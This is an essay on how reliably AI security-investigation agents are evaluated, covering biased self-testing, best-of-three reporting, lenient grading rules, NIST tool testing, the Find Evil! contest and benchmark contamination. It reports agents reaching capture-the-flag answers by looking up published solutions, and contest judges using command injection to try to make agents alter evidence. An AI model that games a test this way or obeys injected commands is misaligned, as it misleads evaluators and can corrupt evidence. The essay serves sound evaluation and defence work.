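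The difference matters most for claims that failure is rare. If an agent passed 794 independent cases without a mistake, its failure rate would probably be below 0.4%. With 129 independent cases, the limit would be about 2.3%, six times as high.

Variants are still useful because they can show whether an agent depends on a particular file name or time of day, and a developer can produce them with little effort. But results should be available for each pattern. If the 14 attacks that SIR-Bench's agent missed were single variants of 14 patterns, the agent is slightly unreliable on many kinds of attack. If they were every variant of two patterns, an attacker who uses either pattern will evade the agent every time.

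### Choosing the run and scoring it

A developer who shows one run of an agent often has several to choose from. If the agent succeeds on a case 70% of the time, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so a developer who runs it three times will have a success to show about 97% of the time. The audience can't tell from the successful run whether any others failed.

A developer can innocently end up recording only a successful run. Perhaps the network was slow in the first run and the model misread a file in the second. The developer fixes what looks like a technical problem, tries again, and records the run that worked. In the abstract for his talk *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation*, Lee mentions more than 40 hours of testing and promises that the audience will see the agent work, "Mostly". There is no sign that he picked the best of several final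 runs, but the number of runs has not been published.

How much the makers raise a score by reporting the best of three results depends on whether they choose the best result for each case or the best complete run. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 independent cases, choosing the best result for each case raises the score to about 97%. Choosing the best complete run raises it only to about 74%, because the successes and failures within each run largely balance out. If the agent always fails on the same 30 cases, neither method raises the score. A "best of three" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the makers used.

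Makers also choose the grading rule. Moon and colleagues give the example of ThreaTrace, one of the nine detectors they audited. On one set of computer records, it raised 994 alarms, only seven of them on items that ThreaTrace's own answer key lists as part of the attack. Counted that way, its precision is 0.7%, but ThreaTrace reports 93.8%.

The difference comes from a scoring rule that counts an attack item as detected if there is an alarm close to it in the graph, and ignores false alarms that are close to an attack item. The scorer counted 12,847 correct detections this way, far more than the number of alarms. The rule can be defended because an analyst who examines a neighbouring item might notice the attack, but the result isn't precision in the usual sense. When Moon and colleagues replaced ThreaTrace's key with another team's, the same alarms and rule gave 3.7%.

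### Experience from intrusion detection

Intrusion detection researchers have long worried about this kind of gap. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine-learning detectors did so well in research but were rarely used in practice. Their explanations included the great variety of real network traffic, the serious consequences of mistakes and the difficulty of evaluating detectors soundly.

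Arp and colleagues later looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and 73% used information that would not have been available in practice. More than half tested their systems only in a laboratory without adequately discussing the practical limits. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes.

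These were respected papers that had passed peer review, and Arp and colleagues stress that they don't want to blame anybody. They asked the papers' authors for their views, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own work might contain at least one of the mistakes. Of these, 92% agreed that laboratory-only tests were common in the field. This supports the claim that honest and capable people overestimate their own systems. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from testing one's own work, because outsiders can also choose unrepresentative data.

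Outside re-evaluation has changed some conclusions. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) retested several graph-based detectors on public data that met its own quality requirements. Some detectors raised an alert about the attack but gave too little information about the programs involved to support an investigation. Their makers could truthfully report that they caught the attack, even if an analyst found them of little help. Guerra and colleagues weren't disinterested either, since they had a detector of their own in the comparison, but they report that it clearly beat the other learned systems on only one of the main data sets.

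Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for investigation agents, in which the makers and an outsider test the same version. The argument that makers' scenarios overstate an agent's reliability therefore rests on how these tests work and on experience with older detectors, and the size of the overstatement is unknown.

### Objections

Developers have to test their own agents. They need to run tests after every change, often many times a day, and see the answers to find out what went wrong. No outside laboratory could do this for them. Tuning an agent on such cases is a good way to improve it, but once the makers have used a case this way, success on it is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a new one. According to SANS Institute, Lee has compared most current harnesses to "cars built in a garage" that still need crash tests.

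Self-built tests can also be hard. In SIR-Bench, the team's own agent made well under half of the findings that required searching, so the team didn't choose only easy cases. Difficulty counts in a test's favour, but it doesn't make the test independent. An agent that finds 42% of the evidence in its makers' hard cases might find 30% in equally hard cases from somebody else, because it would lose the advantages of familiar techniques and tuning.

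A maker's bad results deserve more trust than its good ones. The practices discussed in this section mostly raise the score, so a weakness that still appears is probably real. A buyer can take SIR-Bench's poor results on malicious files as a serious warning about the agent it tested, at least where the agent has only the same logs. The buyer can treat the 97.1% detection rate as closer to the best they could expect.

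A harder objection is that some vendors benefit from low scores. Simbian's Cyber Defense Benchmark tests language models in a fairly simple harness, and all of them failed. Simbian sells a more sophisticated harness, so this result is good publicity for the company. If the choice of cases and grading rules can make a product look better than it is, it can also make the alternatives look worse.

This objection is right, and it limits the argument to tests of the makers' own agent. When a company tests a rival's product or a model without its usual tools, there is no reason to expect the score to be too high, and it may be too low. The same company can produce both kinds of error if it compares its own carefully tuned agent with a competitor's agent that it set up in an afternoon. Each score might be accurate for the test as it was run, but the difference would partly reflect how much time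 the company had spent on each agent.

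## Who builds, holds and runs the tests

An outside tester can remove much of the bias in a maker's own test, but a test can be only partly independent. Someone has to write the requirements, build the cases, run the agent and grade its reports. One team did almost all of this for SIR-Bench. A buyer who reads that an agent was "independently tested" should ask who did each part.

| Role | Risk if the maker does it alone | What the maker can reasonably do |
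| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the requirements | Duties that the agent handles badly never become requirements | Comment publicly on a draft |
| Building the cases | The cases share the agent's blind spots, and the maker can tune the agent on them | Contribute to an open practice set |
| Running the agent | The maker can fix problems between runs and show the best one | Install the agent and choose its settings, then hand it over before anyone opens the evidence |
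| Grading | The maker can choose a lenient rule, or blame the answer key for the agent's mistakes | Dispute a grade, if the tester publishes the objection and the reply |

Writing the requirements is the safest role to share with the agents' makers, because anyone who reads the published list can notice an omission. Building the test cases is the riskiest to share, because a missing attack is much harder to notice. Makers should help run their agents, so that a bad setup doesn't lower the scores.

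### NIST's division of the work

NIST gives vendors little control over CFTT. A law enforcement steering committee chooses which kinds of tools and which products to test. A vendor can ask for a test, but the committee decides. After public comment on the specification, NIST acquires the tool, chooses the test cases that fit the tool's features, runs them and writes the report. The committee and the vendor then review the report, so the vendor can point out mistakes before the US Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

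A similar committee for investigation agents would need a wider membership. Police officers alone might not give enough weight to a SOC manager's worries about missed attacks and wasted hours, or to a defence lawyer's worry about even one false sentence concerning a client.

Testing capacity would be a bigger problem. Barbara Guttman, who led the NIST group responsible for software quality, said in Forensic Focus' *Put Your Lab's Existing Tools And Processes To Work* that forensic tools already needed far more testing than NIST's laboratory could do. Agents would add to that work because they change often, and a test report that took six months to produce would describe a version few people still used.

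In 2017, NIST announced federated testing for forensic tools, in which it packages its tests so that other laboratories can run them on their own equipment. A laboratory can keep the results, share them with colleagues or send them to NIST. By 2020, NIST had collected results from 27 such tests. The contributors included defence counsel in Missouri, a transit police department and university students. NIST was also planning a database in which readers could search all the reports or only NIST's own.

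A kit for agents would contain the evidence, the instructions and a grading program. Running it in 27 laboratories would show whether an agent's results are reproducible, but it would not add any cases. Laboratories might send in only the results they found interesting, so they should register each test before running it. A kit that many people have won't stay secret for long. According to Guttman, some vendors already wanted to adapt NIST's kit for their own products.

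### Testing human examiners

NIST has also tested people. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave examiners simulated cases and looked only at their answers, not their tools or methods. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions, and participants could skip any of them.

| | Phone case | Computer case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | A possible murder | A suspected theft of company secrets |
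| People registered | 394 | 450 |
| People who returned answers | 77 | 102 |
| Average number correct, of 24 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Lowest and highest | 10 and 23 | 12 and 23 |

Nobody got every question right in either case. The examiners did very well on basic questions. For example, all 77 correctly named the program the phone's owner had used to discuss an illegal deal. They did worse when a tool could mislead them. One question asked whether the computer held any documents from a Korean word processor. Only 31 of the 102 examiners got this right, and 56 got it wrong. Most commercial tools wrongly identify one of the computer's system files as such a document, so many examiners probably repeated their tool's error. An agent that uses the same tools could easily make the same mistake.

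These averages are not a reliable human baseline for agents. Fewer than a quarter of the people who registered for each case finished it, and NIST could verify little about them beyond a working email address. Guttman and colleagues also considered the scenarios harder than most casework and were not trying to establish an error rate. The design is still worth copying, because giving agents and examiners the same evidence and questions would be better than comparing an agent's score with an estimate of what people can do.

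The US Secret Service and the National White Collar Crime Center built the cases, so the people being tested had no part in building them. However, both organisations train many examiners. If their courses teach a mistaken assumption, the answer key might contain it too, and examiners who share the mistake would be marked correct.

### Find Evil!

The closest thing to such a test for investigation agents is Find Evil!, the contest that Mulder won. It ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026. According to SANS Institute, which organised it, 4,413 people registered and the contest received 291 entries, 123 of which met the requirements. Ninety practising incident responders then carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per qualifying entry.

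The judging had three rounds. In the first, the judges ran the agents on case data instead of relying on the documentation. In the second, they tested the safeguards by trying to make the agents alter the evidence, for example by injecting commands or reaching files outside the permitted folders. In the third, they reran the finalists on evidence that the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw records. Almost every entry blocked the attempts to alter evidence. The fifth-placed agent, Protocol SIFT++, blocked all 14 attempts, and the evidence's hash did not change.

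The contest separated the roles fairly well. SANS Institute set the requirements, the teams built the agents, and practitioners ran and graded them. But the institute was not neutral. Every team had to extend the institute's own agent, Protocol SIFT, and the institute distributes the winning agents with its SIFT Workstation. Rob T. Lee, who built Protocol SIFT and started the contest, was also listed as a judge.

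*The Speed Problem*, a copy of the contest's entry page, lists the eight parts each entry needed, including public code, logs, instructions for running the agent and an accuracy report. The accuracy report had to list the agent's false alarms, missed traces and invented claims. Accuracy was one of six judging criteria, alongside autonomy, breadth and depth of analysis, safeguards, traceability and ease of use, and autonomy was the tiebreaker. Mulder could therefore have taken first place without being the most accurate agent.

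The institute's results page is promotional, and nearly all the judges' comments on it are praise. It doesn't give any agent's score on the unseen evidence. The most useful figure comes from one of the judges, Luke Pearson, who ran Mulder on a test disk image and reported that it found 119 of 143 traces of the break-in, or 83%. This is better evidence than a maker's own score, because Pearson didn't build the agent and his figure includes 24 misses. But it comes from one disk, and in the quotation Pearson doesn't mention false alarms or who compiled the list of 143. He also doesn't identify the missed traces, which matters because missing one program that lets the attacker back in would be much worse than missing 24 minor log entries.

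During one judge's rerun, Protocol SIFT++ withdrew its earlier "confirmed" finding of a rootkit, a program that hides an attacker's presence. SANS Institute rightly presents this as a success for self-correction, but someone who had stopped after the earlier run would have had a false finding marked as confirmed. The fourth-placed agent's 98.6% recall on 552 attacks seems to come from its team's own tests.

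The accuracy reports may be the contest's best idea, though they can only cover failures that a team knows about. SANS Institute says that teams that documented their failures did better than teams that claimed perfection. According to one *accuracy report*, apparently from another entrant, the agent found only seven of 14 items in NIST's public Hacking Case. The report lists what the agent missed, including browser history and USB records. It also describes a control case in which an encryption program is present but nothing shows that anyone misused it, so the right verdict is "indeterminate".

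There are few accounts from outside the institute. *find evil self correcting dfir agent* describes a contest judged on "honesty over perfection", but its author, vinayvobbili, had entered the contest. Nobody independent of the contest appears to have repeated the judging.

### Open cases, secret cases

One of the judges reported that Protocol SIFT++ scored a perfect F1 of 1.00 on a practice case called M57, measured against a public answer key. A public key lets anyone check the score, but the score alone doesn't show whether the agent investigated the case or the model had already memorized the answers.

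Keeping an answer key secret, on the other hand, makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in it. NIST published the evidence and questions from its study of examiners but not the answer key. One question about a deleted search term was rated "basic", yet only 19 of 77 examiners got it right. Guttman and colleagues suggest that it was difficult because it took several steps. That is plausible, but a mistake in the key would produce the same result, and outsiders can't check which answer NIST marked as correct. NIST did publish the key to the *Data Leakage Case*, which allowed people to find mistakes in it.

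Contamination can happen in training or during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for answers to get into training data. Developers may collect the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. They may also train a model on similar questions, or deliberately include the test to raise their score. Paraphrased answers can contaminate a model too, and a search of the training data for exact copies can miss them. During the test, an agent with internet access may look up the solution.

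### What SIABench shows about contamination

Public exercises are useful material for a benchmark because somebody has already built the evidence and solved the case. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built SIABench from 25 free exercises on three training websites, with 229 questions in all. A separate part of the benchmark has 135 alerts, 80 of them false. The researchers derived the exercise answers from published write-ups, which they checked against the evidence. Those write-ups may have been in the models' training data.

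The researchers tried to make the exercises harder to recognise. They had a language model paraphrase each description, replaced the names of companies and people with phrases such as "an employee", and gave the evidence files neutral names. Of the 11 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each exercise, but answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 exercises.

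Jajodia and colleagues also tested three models on network exercises published after the models' training data ended, to check for contamination. They reported those results as a share of all questions but their main results as averages per exercise. The table includes only network exercises and uses averages per exercise throughout, recalculated from the published counts.

| Model | SIABench, 8 exercises | 7 exercises from after April 2024 | 4 exercises from after September 2024 |
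| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.6% | 60.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | Not tested | 85.0% |

The researchers' conclusion that contamination had little influence is too strong. They based it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beating GPT-4o on both old and new exercises, but contamination could raise both models' scores without changing their order. Choosing versions by their test scores had this effect on the intrusion detectors that Moon and colleagues studied. Both models scored lower on the seven newer exercises, by 8 and 13 percentage points.

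But the drop doesn't prove contamination either. GPT-4o scored 37.5% on one set of new exercises and 74.6% on the other, although neither could have been in its original training data. Difficulty clearly affects scores more than any contamination that this comparison could detect. The newer exercises also kept their original wording, which sometimes contains hints. When a question mentioned a PHP file, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for that type of file and found the attacker's web address. When the researchers removed the hint, it searched for other types and found nothing.

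Measurements from offensive security are a little clearer. In capture-the-flag exercises, a solver breaks into a test system and proves it by submitting a hidden piece of text called the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused public collection but only 6.3% in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions. Some of the increase may not have been cheating, since an agent can also use the web to read a program's manual.

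CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, found much less cheating in its own logs. On Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, at least 0.3% of attempts succeeded because the model found the answer online. CAISI identified three cases with GPT-5, one with o3, and none with the other models it tested. These are 2025 models, and the figure covers only lookups that reviewers caught. A model that remembered a solution from training would leave no search in the log. CAISI also found that it had never told the models not to look up Cybench solutions.

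### Remedies and their limits

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the remedy that fails to prevent it. This classification is useful because no common remedy prevents every kind.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it fails to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rename files and people, and shift the times | Recall that depends on a familiar name or date | Recognition of the same sequence of events |
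| Publish fresh cases on a schedule | Training on a case before its release | Lookups once somebody posts a solution; differences in difficulty between releases |
| Seal the answers and publish their hash | Changes to the key after the results are in | Other people solving the case and posting the answers; mistakes in the key |
| Cut off the network | Lookups during the test | Recall from training |
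| Retire old cases | Further reliance on cases that models may know | Contamination before retirement |

Renaming a network capture leaves the addresses inside it unchanged, and an agent could still recognise the capture if a write-up quotes them. Cyber Defense Benchmark goes further by altering the times and computer names in the records. Even then, an agent might recognise a well-known attack from the order of its steps, and careless changes could leave contradictions that would not appear in a real computer's records.

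Fresh cases are more convincing but soon run short. Jajodia and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their comparison because its training data ran to July 2025 and too few exercises with verified answers had appeared since. A new set of cases may also be easier than the last. Testers can correct for this by running some older agents on both sets, if those agents are still available.

To seal an answer key, the builders compute its hash and publish the hash before the test. When they release the key, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody altered the key to suit a result. Short answers need extra protection. If the builders published the hash of "02:14" alone, someone could hash all 1,440 minutes in a day and see which one matched. The builders therefore need to add a long random string to the answer before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the key.

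Cutting off the network can be unfair to the agent, since human analysts look things up too. CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline, but in its cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. It also uses several language models to review the logs for cheating, and people check what the models flag. The reviewers do better when they have the intended solution, so CAISI suggests that developers might share solutions only on request instead of posting them publicly.

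Commercial models usually run on their developer's servers. An agent that uses one has to send evidence there, so the developer receives part of a "held-out" case the first time anyone uses it. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the data or train on it, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply. If the tester doesn't trust the developer, the safest course is to use each held-out case for only one round of testing, which is expensive.

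### Three layers

No single collection of tests can be open enough for others to check, secret enough for its results to be trusted, and similar enough to a particular company's incidents. A reasonable arrangement would have three layers of tests, each with a different owner.

Anyone could download the open practice set, including its evidence, answer keys and grading program. Makers would use it to improve their agents, and laboratories could run it as a federated kit. Users would also find mistakes in the answer keys. Scores on the set would show that an agent works at all, but nobody should cite them as evidence that it is reliable.

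An organisation that doesn't sell agents would build the held-out set of cases, publish hashes of the answer keys, and run a fixed version of each agent on the cases several times. People from security operations centres and courts, along with defence lawyers, would agree on the requirements. The organisation would publish results for each kind of attack and each error condition. After a set period, it would move the cases into the open set so that outsiders could check the earlier grades.

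**A trial on the user's own past cases.** Before relying on an agent, a company would give it evidence from closed incidents and harmless alerts, without the original reports. Where the agent's conclusion differed from the original, an analyst would check both without knowing which was the agent's. This is the only layer that tests the agent on the company's own log formats, gaps and habits. The original conclusions may be wrong, so the analyst should also check some cases where the two agree.

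The last layer probably takes the least work. Suppose a company runs the agent on 100 closed alerts and it disagrees with the old verdict on 20. Checking those 20 would take 25 hours at 75 minutes each, the average in Prophet Security's survey. But few companies have enough past attacks to show that an agent rarely misses one. They could pool their counts without sharing the evidence, as long as they tested the same version and graded it in the same way. Ten companies with 30 independent attacks each would have 300, about enough to show a miss rate below 1% if the agent missed none.

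The held-out set would take the most work to build. To show a failure rate below 5%, it would need about 60 independent attacks, plus benign cases. If each attack took one person a week to stage, document and check, the attacks alone would take more than a year of work. That estimate may be low, since M57-Patents occupied four researchers for 17 days. Running the tests also takes time. If each of the 1,775 evaluations in Find Evil! took an hour, the judges did roughly a year of full-time work. The contest's prizes, just over $22,000 in total, would not have paid for that work.

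Makers are the obvious people to pay for testing because they profit from a good result, but a tester who depends on a maker's fees has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this problem, every maker that wanted a result could pay the same fee for each version into a common fund, and the committee of users would choose the tester. Insurers and large buyers could contribute too, since they bear much of the cost when an agent misses an attack. Public money has supported CFTT for more than two decades, and it would best suit the open set, which everyone can use and nobody can easily charge for. Companies would have to pay for their own trials, though a maker that wanted a company's business might offer to run the trial for free. The company should then accept the software but do the grading itself.
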